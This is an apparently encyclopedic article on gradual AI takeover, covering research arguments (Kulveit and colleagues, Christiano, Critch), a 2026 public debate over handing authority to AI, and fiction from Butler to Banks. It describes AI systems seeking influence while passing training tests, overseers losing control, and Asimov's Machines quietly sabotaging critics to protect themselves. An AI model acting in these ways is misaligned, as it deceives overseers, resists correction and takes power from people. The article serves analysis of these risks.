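# Slow AI Takeover: Scenarios and Mechanisms of Gradual Power Concentration

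## What a slow takeover is

A slow AI takeover is a hypothetical process in which people lose control over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without a coup. Control may pass to AI systems, or to the few people who own and direct them. AI risk researchers have mostly written about sudden seizures of power, and the slow version got its current name only in 2025.

Suppose a company makes hammers and employs 300 people. It first lets an AI system screen job applicants, because the system gets through them in an hour and the people it recommends turn out well. A year later the company also hands purchasing to the system, which compares steel prices around the clock and finds suppliers that the buyers missed. The buyers retire and the company does not replace them. Then the directors begin to ask the system which products to drop and where to build, and they find that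 they do worse when they overrule it. Each of these choices is sensible, and shareholders would have had good reason to complain if the directors had refused. Ten years later the directors still meet and sign off on decisions, but nobody could run the company without the system, because nobody there knows the suppliers, can judge an applicant or could draw up a plan.

Published versions of the story add the pressures that companies face. In the three described here, no machine disobeys anyone. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an October 2026 article for general readers, the owner of an imaginary "Hammer Co." does not want to dismiss workers whose families he knows, but he does so once a competitor has cheaper robot labour. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, an imaginary board changes course against its AI's advice,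 and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes the end point in *The Silent Consensus*, an autumn 2026 essay that gives his own views. In his example, AI systems do a company's research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital, and human involvement only slows things down.

### What each kind of takeover needs from the AI

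In an *abrupt takeover*, AI systems seize control within a short period, by force, deception or a sudden gain in capability. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, described a current version of this scenario in three lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Such a takeover requires AI systems that aim to rule, are willing to treat people as obstacles, and have large advantages over people. Christiano considers hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons possible sources of these advantages.

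*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden jump in capability or a plot among AI systems, even if the systems do exactly what their operators ask. The systems would have to be better or cheaper than people at almost everything society now needs people for, including paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship.

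*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a demanding assumption. If progress stalled when machines were excellent at bookkeeping but poor at negotiation, a company would keep its human negotiators, and they would keep their leverage. A gradual takeover also requires competition strong enough that those who hold back lose out, and institutions that fail to correct the drift. Training AI systems to be honest and obedient would therefore remove most of the danger of an abrupt takeover but leave most of the danger of a gradual one. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

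### Speed, recipient and intention

The phrase "AI takeover" conflates three questions: how fast control moves, who receives it, and whether anyone intended the result. People who disagree about AI takeover are sometimes answering different questions.

*Power concentration* means that control over resources and decisions passes to fewer holders, whether people, organisations or machines. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* covers a fast and deliberate form, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take control of economies, militaries and governments. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described a slower route in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Voters pick whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and grow richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people get to read. These oligarchs certainly intend to use their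 power, but they need not have planned how they gained it.

Some people would hand over control on purpose. In *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI, distinguishes two positions. "Successionism", which he rejects, is the view that AI systems should replace humans as rulers even if this sacrifices human lives or interests. "Handoverism" is the view that people should put their own interests first, and that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests well. He regards the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution, and sees no reason to exempt it from automation if machines do the job better.

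The three questions have independent answers, as the following cases show. Entries that name no source are hypothetical.

| Speed and recipient | Somebody intends the result | Nobody intends the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, to machines | AI agents overthrow a government (Christiano and Wiblin) | In a financial crash, governments put AI systems in charge of emergency decisions and cannot take them back |
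| Fast, to a few people | A small group uses AI to capture an army and a state (80,000 Hours) | A war ruins every large AI company but one, and every ministry now depends on its owners |
| Slow, to machines | Citizens choose, in stages, to let aligned AI govern (*Against Against Handover*) | Firms and ministries each delegate for good reasons of their own (Kulveit and colleagues) |
| Slow, to a few people | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with obedient machines over fifteen years | Market competition leaves a few owners with extraordinary power (*The Silent Consensus*) |

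In the slow, unintended cases, people intend each step, but nobody chooses the combined result. The hammer company's directors, for example, meant to automate purchasing. Ball makes the same point when he writes that each decision to delegate can make sense on its own terms.

Making AI obedient does not settle who controls it. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the lucky case in which AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that the operators would then no longer need anyone else. Alexander shares this worry, because would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers to go along with them, and obedient machines would remove that need. He therefore thinks it may be safer to give an aligned AI some authority of its own than to trust whoever commands it. If he is right, making AI obedient to prevent rule by machines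 can increase the risk of rule by a few people, which is one reason the relation between the two risks is in dispute.

### Power, as distinct from wealth, title and comfort

Here, *power* means the ability to change outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control similarly, as the ability both to set plausibly attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. The paper adds that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. For example, a household can lose control of its electricity supply but still control how it brings up its children. The paper also points out that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it.

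A practical way to test whether people have power is to ask what would happen if they wanted something different. People can have wealth or legal authority and still be unable to change the outcome. The voters in Hadshar's story are rich but could not change their country's foreign policy. The directors of the hammer company may dismiss the AI system whenever they like, but the company would fail within the month. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same condition for a whole civilisation, in which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone.

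Comfort is the most misleading of the three because it can rise while people lose power. Ball compares people in such a future to passengers in a very nice car who have no say in where it goes. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people she met in San Francisco's AI industry count a comfortable life under a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. She asks what democracy would mean in that future, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She and Alexander differ here in their values. He judges a government by how well it serves individuals, while she sees self-determination as a large part of what needs protecting.

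Humanity has something to lose in a slow takeover, even if nobody controls the world now. Ball grants that no single "we" decides where the world goes, but argues that human beings collectively still have primacy, since no other species seriously competes with them for resources. This holds for humanity as a whole. It applies less clearly to the many people who have little influence today, and whose loss would therefore be harder to see.

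Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, like a founder whose stake in a growing company falls from half to one per cent while its value rises. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, could drop towards zero in this scenario while public payments kept everyone prosperous. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, much as rising rents in a booming city price out a tenant whose wages stand still.

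### Terms for how the change happens

*Delegation* is letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. A driver who follows the navigation app without looking at the road signs has delegated the route. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that automation can remove people from a decision entirely, or AI systems can in effect join the group that decides. The case he finds most subtle is "agenda control", in which people still choose, but only from options an AI has picked. For example, a manager might interview only the five applicants on an AI system's shortlist and never learn who else applied.

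*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system or an institution follows the wishes of the people it should serve. A bus company is well aligned with its passengers if the buses run when people need to travel. Often the company does this because it needs the fares, not because a rule requires it. *Implicit alignment* is this tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service or attention. A *rentier state* has less implicit alignment because it lives mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that does not depend on its citizens' work. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states running on AI could come to resemble oil states in this respect.

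*Positive feedback* occurs when a change has effects that push it further in the same direction; "positive" does not imply approval. For example, when some shops on a street close, fewer people come to shop there, and more shops close. *Negative feedback* occurs when the effects push against the change, as when a long queue at one checkout sends customers to another. Kulveit and colleagues expect positive feedback in skills because firms and workers who foresee automation will stop paying for training, which will leave people worse at the job and make automation more attractive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the loop across society, where people who earn less pay for fewer independent newspapers and universities, politicians face fewer critics, and regulation weakens for the companies that gained from automation.

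*Path dependence* means that early events, even small ones, affect which of several outcomes occurs. The first dozen people to cross a new lawn can determine where the path runs for decades. A *threshold* is a level beyond which a system moves to a different lasting state. For example, a village school closes when its enrollment falls below the minimum. *Hysteresis* means that removing the cause of a change does not undo the change. If ten children move to the village the year after the school closes, it stays shut.

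*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that has become very difficult or impossible to leave. A mild case is a family whose photographs, payments and messages all depend on one company's phones. The term matters because dependence alone is common and often harmless. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, depends completely on the surgeon, but only for a short time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly reserves permanent disempowerment for cases that combine a loss of influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. The hammer company is somewhere in between. It could hire buyers and planners again if any still exist and its competitors leave it enough time.

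### How slow is slow

A takeover is "slow" relative to how quickly institutions can respond. A legislature commonly takes years to notice a problem, agree on a remedy, pass it and enforce it, and a profession may need a decade to train new members. An abrupt takeover is complete before any of these responses can begin. During a slow one, voters, courts and regulators have many chances to act, but they either don't take them or respond too weakly each time.

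The number of years matters less than this comparison. Some novels spread the takeover over centuries. Recent writing tends to allow a decade or two. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment*, for example, sets its account around 2049. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that in "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. "Gradual" also does not mean far off. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks the abilities of AI-driven robots, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is at the top of his list of concerns.

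At the short end of that range, a slow takeover is hard to distinguish from an abrupt one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, while employers still face taxes and safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for machines. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. If he is right, a takeover made up entirely of small, reasonable steps could be complete within one parliamentary term.

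### A public argument in autumn 2026

By late 2026 the topic had spread beyond specialists. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis in arguing against giving dominion to robots. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views inside Anthropic, so her report is better evidence of a debate about handover than of how many employees favour it.

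Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him, and Axios stood by its story. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, he called turning over governance to AI a bad idea and complained that people confuse it with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for any one task, but the argument for gradual disempowerment is that handing over enough tasks, one at a time, can amount to handing over governance without a vote. According to Castro, Amodei also said that deployment may have to slow or stop where automation threatens severe job disruption, or where AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision.

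## How fiction has told the story

Fiction writers described a gradual handover of power to machines more than 160 years before AI researchers named it. In most of their stories, people accept each step because it makes life easier or cheaper. The writers disagree about nearly everything else, including whether the machines need minds and whether the people who lose power end up worse off.

### Machines that people breed

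In June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines do not compete for food or mates, so Butler replaced natural selection with selection for usefulness. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and each improvement gives the machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

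In Butler's letter, people mostly hand over their own labour, as more of them each day spend their lives tending machines. Nobody has to agree to the final result, because each improvement is in somebody's interest. Butler expects humans to live comfortably, as dogs and horses do under humans, because machines will still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This is a weak guarantee, because machines lose that reason to treat people kindly once they can do the work themselves. Butler half concedes the point when he notes that machines already help to make machines and that people would like them to do more of it. The present-day worry about implicit alignment applies the same reasoning to institutions, which may stop serving people well once they no longer need human labour.

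Butler closes by demanding the destruction of every machine. If readers answer that this is impossible, he writes, that proves "the mischief is already done". He treats the inability to stop as the sign of servitude, but this test is too broad. People could not give up farming or clothing either, and few would call that servitude. Dependence becomes a loss of power when the thing people depend on can also steer them toward outcomes they do not want, which no steam engine of 1863 could do.

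In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that acted on the warning. He later recalled that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. An Erewhonian scholar publishes a "Book of the Machines", which warns that bondage will arrive too gradually for anyone to notice. A second scholar objects that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. The first scholar wins, and the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle by haggling. Civil wars follow. When the narrator arrives centuries later, officials are appalled to find a watch on him and imprison him.

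In Erewhon, people can still give up their machines because they act on a forecast, before the machines have done much harm, and accept heavy losses. The plot also depends on geography, since Erewhon lies behind a mountain range and no neighbour with steam engines conquers it. A country with armed rivals could not have smashed its machines so safely, which is why modern accounts of gradual disempowerment emphasize competition so heavily.

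### A system nobody understands

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), which he later called a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's utopias, humanity lives underground in identical rooms where buttons supply food, music, medicine and conversation. People have handed over all of material life to one worldwide system, the Machine, which even regulates deaths. The main character, a lecturer called Vashti, sometimes asks for euthanasia after a bad lecture, but the Machine refuses because the death rate may not exceed the birth rate.

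Nothing in the plot requires the Machine to think. There is a Central Committee, but Forster says it is not in charge and only announces changes that some "invincible pressure" has already brought about. Meanwhile, people lose the ability to live any other way. Each technician masters one part of the Machine and understands less and less of his neighbour's, and the people who understood the whole have died, leaving instructions behind. People also grow physically weaker, as the authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow strong and refuse Vashti's rebellious son Kuno permission to become a father.

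Forster shows especially well how people can lose a way out. Visiting the surface of the earth requires a respirator, and hardly anyone wants to go. When the authorities abolish respirators, a few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject, then find that they can compile a perfectly good lecture on the sea from other people's lectures. The only exit disappears with little protest because the people who might have defended it had stopped using it.

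In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine is failing long before anyone recognises it. Sighing noises spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater stinks. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which tells her that any complaint to the Central Committee must go through the Mending committee itself. People get used to each defect. They protest only when their beds fail to appear, and the committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Forster dates the collapse of humanity from the missing beds. But by his own account nobody alive by then could have repaired the Machine, so the point of no return was probably the death of the last person who understood it, which no character mentions.

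Forster's plot requires the world to run on a single system with no backup or competitor. Real networks usually fail in parts, and a local failure shows people what they depend on while they can still act. Vashti's world also dies because the Machine breaks, whereas recent writers such as Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that keep working and get better. A reader who took the collapse as Forster's main lesson would be watching for the wrong warning sign.

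### Perfect servants and unseen planners

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is about machines that never break. Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids, is walking home when he finds a new showroom of sleek black "humanoids", offered on free home trial with no down payment. By the following evening, one of his salesmen has quit because the salesman's own humanoid says he no longer needs to work. A customer has asked for her money back, and the bank, impressed by the size of the humanoids' deposit, has refused Underhill further credit. The trucking company that delivers his stock has already signed itself over to the humanoids, and one of them opens his own kitchen door to him.

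The humanoids ask people to sign over their property in return for service. They bring a proper legal form and invite Underhill to consult his lawyer, though one of them also tells him that he has "no choice, really". His competitors' customers, his creditors and his wife have removed every alternative, each for a sensible reason. This takeover is very fast by institutional standards, since no legislature could react in a day. But its mechanism resembles that of a slow takeover, because almost every step is a sale, a loan decision or a contract.

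The humanoids obey a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm", and they rank the guarding above the obeying. So they confiscate kitchen knives, sewing needles, footballs and sweets. They also take away novels, because the characters are unhappy and get into danger. Underhill cannot work his own bathroom taps. His daughter Gay, who had meant to become a great musician, gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it. Her new teachers are so good that she sees no point in practising. Her loss is the most interesting in the story because a better-written directive would not have prevented it.

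Sledge, an elderly lodger, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, he confesses that he saw they made people miserable only when it was too late to stop them. He and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the central brain that runs every humanoid on every planet. It fails because the humanoids had learned from an earlier assassin's attempt how to shield the brain. They had known about the new weapon all along and let the two men finish it because they wanted the energy source inside. Resistance in the story creates positive feedback, since each failed attempt makes the system harder to attack.

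The dying Sledge then gives up the exemption that had kept the humanoids away from him. They cure him, but they also remove what they describe as a brain tumour, along with his belief that he invented them. Underhill does not want the same operation, so at the end of the story he says he is perfectly happy, which a satisfaction survey would count as a success.

Williamson's plot depends on a rule that nobody can amend and a single brain that enforces it everywhere. If Sledge could have added one line about freedom to the directive, little of the story would remain. So the story is as much about a badly written instruction as about delegation, and it is a poor guide to a world in which many separate AI systems each do what their own operators ask.

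Isaac Asimov published a gentler version, "The Evitable Conflict", in the same magazine three years later, and Deseret News (2026) retold it for a general audience. In 2052, supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy, and people trust them because they have ended famine and unemployment. Then small faults appear, such as one region producing too much steel and a canal falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks for an inspection and learns that no human can carry one out. As Shmoop's study guide *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains, earlier computers helped design the current ones, and the Machines reply only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

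Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, works out that the faults are deliberate. According to LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*, she concludes that the Machines are quietly disrupting the people and companies that threaten their position, because the world would suffer if anyone destroyed them. The damage is slight. A hostile manager loses his post, and his firm does a little worse. Byerley asks whether humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had one, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always controlled it.

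Her answer is the best argument in the story, and people also use it in real debates about AI. But a recession does not affect only critics of the economy, and people who dislike what a market does to them can form a union or change the law. The Machines arrange in advance for their opponents to lose their jobs, and their plan already allows for disobedience. Byerley is right if we judge by what happens when people want a different outcome. The story can leave the reader undecided only because Asimov stipulates that the Machines know what is good for humanity and want nothing else.

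### Who owns the machines, and who can leave

In Asimov's story nobody profits from the Machines, and ownership hardly comes up. Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, made ownership the subject of *Manna* (2003). The takeover begins at a fast-food restaurant in North Carolina, where a program called Manna gives employees step-by-step orders through a headset. The toilets become cleaner, the queues get shorter and profits rise. Other chains install the software because they would lose money without it. The programs at different companies start to share their records, so a worker fired by one cannot get a job with any of the others. Later, robots with good enough vision replace the workers.

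People first hand over the work of middle managers, and few customers or shareholders would object to that. Manna has no ambitions, and its makers never set out to rule anybody, but power still ends up extremely concentrated. The owners of the robots keep the income, and the unemployed live in bleak public dormitories where robots feed them and turn back anyone who tries to leave. By then the unemployed cannot strike, because nobody needs their work.

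The narrator escapes only because his father had bought shares in a project in Australia, where the shareholders own the robots in common and divide the output equally. Brain argues that the same technology can produce either society, depending on who owns it. He is less convincing on politics, because he explains little about why American voters, who vastly outnumber the owners, fail to tax them in time. The Australian residents also hand over some control by accepting spinal implants and giving up anonymity, which Brain presents as an improvement.

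Iain M. Banks made machine rule attractive in his Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. AI systems called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds where trillions of people live. These people have no money and almost no laws. They live for centuries, mostly in good health, and spend their time on games, art and love affairs. They have handed production, defence and most of government to the Minds, and they accept this because the Minds do the work far better and seem to enjoy it.

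Unlike Williamson's citizens, Banks's can leave their society. Individuals can emigrate, and when the Culture goes to war, a faction that opposes the war secedes. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks argued that life in space favours this freedom because a self-sufficient ship or habitat can move away from anyone who tries to dominate it. If he is right, people's protection comes from mobility and abundance, so the argument is much weaker on a single crowded planet.

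The novels also include objections to the Culture. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) fights for a religious empire against the Culture because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game-player into a mission abroad. He learns only afterwards how thoroughly the Minds used him to bring down an empire, though his life at home is as pleasant as ever. The Culture depends on its Minds staying benevolent indefinitely towards people whose work they do not need, and Banks makes this possible by making the Minds fond of humans. Handoverists, in Scott Alexander's sense, would find much of this arrangement acceptable, but they would still need a reason to expect real systems to have the Minds' temperament.

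### Revolt, and the wider run of AI stories

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", begins much like these stories. A factory sells artificial workers to the whole world, governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop having children. Then the robots, which one of the factory's scientists has made more human, issue a manifesto and kill everyone except one builder. At that point the play becomes a story of abrupt takeover. The audience knows who the enemy is and when the fighting starts, whereas Vashti and Underhill never know either so clearly.

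In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mainly from the English-speaking West, and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For each pair, the table adds an example from the stories above.

| Hope | Matching fear | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Sledge gets his health back and loses his past |
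| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The workers in *Manna* |
| Gratification: machines fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Vashti, who dreads being touched |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers | The robot soldiers of *R.U.R.* |

Cave and Dihal think each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machine. Only the last pair requires a rebellion, so a slow takeover can involve any of the first three. Their survey is good evidence of what writers and readers have had on their minds, but it cannot show which of the fears is likely to come true, and writers in other languages might have produced different pairs. They also argue that such portrayals can affect how people build and regulate AI, even where they have little to do with the technology.

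### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected to using stories as evidence in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that people discussing AI cited *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though they were historical cases. He argued that an author chooses the outcome and everything that leads to it, without attaching probabilities to any of it. Saying "it won't be like the film" doesn't help much, because people still start from the film and adjust too little.

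Detail makes this worse, because it can make a plot feel more believable while making it less probable. If a story depends on five independent developments, each with an even chance of happening, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 32. Williamson's plot needs perfect robots, an unalterable directive, one central brain, a public that signs the forms and a failed counter-attack, and most of these surely have a less than even chance.

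Agreement between stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because their writers read each other and sold to the same editors. John W. Campbell published Williamson's story about the humanoids in *Astounding* and, three years later, Asimov's story about the Machines in the same magazine. Both are about robots that protect people too well, but they are hardly independent observations.

Fiction also distorts slow takeover in predictable ways. A plot is easier to follow with one system in it, so Forster has the Machine and Williamson has the central brain, whereas the gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns thousands of firms and ministries that never coordinate. Readers want a turning point, so the beds fail to appear in Forster's story and the weapon fails in Williamson's. Readers also want a character who sees what is happening, such as Kuno or Sledge. A real slow takeover might have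 no such witness, or thousands who disagree about what they are seeing.

A story can still suggest a mechanism worth checking. The mechanism can be real even when the plot around it is absurd, and it usually needs far fewer assumptions. Williamson used Gay's violin in 1947 to suggest that people will stop learning a skill once machines are hopelessly better at it, and board games have since provided a partial test. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still study and play chess. But Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, retired in 2019 and said one reason was that even the top human would face an opponent nobody could defeat. Amateurs who play for pleasure seem to carry on, while someone whose aim was to be the best may not. This guess is more useful than Williamson's, though two games cannot show whether it holds for skills that people learn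 to earn a living.

Forster's respirators suggest another check, which an organisation could run on itself. It would list the manual procedures it keeps in case its automated systems fail, then find out when anyone last used them, who could still use them, and whether anyone would complain if next year's budget cut them.

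## Scenarios written as arguments

Since 2016, several researchers and one blogger have described slow takeovers to argue that they could happen. They invented their scenarios too, so Yudkowsky's warning about detail still applies. But readers can check each step of an argument and ask which steps the conclusion depends on.

### Companies that serve only each other

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone involved wants something other than batteries: the inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then, to raise profits, the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive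 with a program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, leaving no one in the chain who wants anything.

Alexander thought that an economy of such companies would show all the usual signs of growth. It would dig mines, build factories and sell robots, all to no purpose. In his simplest example, one company buys steel and sells mining robots, and another buys mining robots and sells steel. They could trade and expand forever without a human customer.

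Alexander also gives good reasons to doubt this. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so nobody would have a motive to finance a loop that leaves people out. People should also be the ultimate shareholders, however many funds stand in between. A loop might still form by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Or the economy might drift, if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from a shopper and each layer gets the next one's needs slightly wrong. If each layer lost 1% of the original purpose, about 37% would survive a hundred layers. But this assumes that the errors accumulate, and a company that misjudges its customers usually finds out.

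Alexander thought automated companies would be very hard to regulate. For example, someone could write a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays anybody who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running as long as drivers and passengers used it. He did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His essay describes what might happen if AI improved slowly enough to spread through business first.

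### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019, seven years before his warning about an abrupt takeover. He wanted to replace the popular image of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. The essay assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. The first of its two parts does not depend on any AI system seeking power.

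Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that are quick to measure. Suppose Alice is running for office. Her campaign can try thousands of messages on voters like Bob and keep the ones that win votes. The campaign cannot help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country this way, because there is no quick way to measure whether his answer is right. Better machine learning therefore helps more with persuading Bob than with informing him. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and improving their lives.

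Institutions already rely on such measures, which work tolerably well at first. A police force that wants fewer complaints will start by catching more burglars. With much more powerful optimization, it will find easier methods, such as hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. People notice this and improve the measure. Eventually, the improvements become too complicated for unaided humans, so people hand that job to AI systems as well, which also need a measurable target. Millions of AI systems pursuing simple targets then oppose attempts at large-scale reform.

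Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people do get richer for a while, and the AI systems are optimizing partly for the appearance of prosperity. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether the systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

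Schools that teach to the test are a familiar example of the early steps. The argument depends on people eventually losing the ability to fix their measures, and Christiano gives reasons for expecting this but no data. Auditors and journalists could also use AI tools to look for falsified crime figures.

### Systems that gain influence by being useful

The second part of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tests a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because good work gets it more responsibility. Test results therefore cannot reliably distinguish it from a system that just does its job.

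Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, which is a reason to expect many such systems. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to pretend to. He compares efforts to catch influence-seekers to an immune system, and argues that they work only while the overseer knows more than the system it is checking. Once AI systems can outthink people, the overseer has to be an AI system too, and it may want influence itself.

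At first, the influence-seekers give good advice and make money for their owners. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with its investors' money. If people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack strains many automated systems at once. Some misbehave, which disrupts others, and the influence-seekers now have more to gain from the breakdown than from cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders find that an order they gave has no effect and that their emergency response doesn't work either.

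This scenario starts slowly and ends abruptly. One commenter on the essay worried that readers would miss the ending and imagine a future without robot armies, although AI systems that control military force could take anything by force. The scenario's two problems, the pursuit of bad measures and the presence of influence-seekers, are also separable, so solving one would not solve the other.

In a December 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not take the work back. Once they have delegated it to AI systems equivalent to 100 billion employees, they have no other way to get it done. The AI systems could also stop them, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that oppose the change. Of these three obstacles, only the lack of an alternative would remain if the systems were perfectly obedient.

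### Automated companies that outcompete supervised ones

In March 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes a "production web" of automated companies. Technology firms start selling software that advises managers, and the managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities make deals very quickly, so they increasingly trade with each other. When robot factories join them, the group becomes self-sufficient, and within a few years most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

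Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers, which is the test in competition law. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

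Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax these rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or decline. People call for a shutdown, but it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

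Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it tends to reach the same outcome regardless of who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Competition has a similar effect on automation, because a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that will. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce competitive pressure.

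This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to detailed stories, because a scenario becomes more probable if any of a thousand companies can take each step. But Critch's versions also share steps, such as the failure of regulation, and changing the other details does not make those steps more likely.

It is also unclear why the companies' owners lose out. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training the software to be productive. If so, the software has the wrong goals, and better training might prevent the disaster. If the software instead obeys its owners, they should keep receiving the profits and could spend them on clean water. Competition could still push owners to give up control of obedient software. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week, but rivals that skip such meetings win the contracts. The board might tell the AI to stop waiting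 for approval, even though it wishes every other board would start meeting again.

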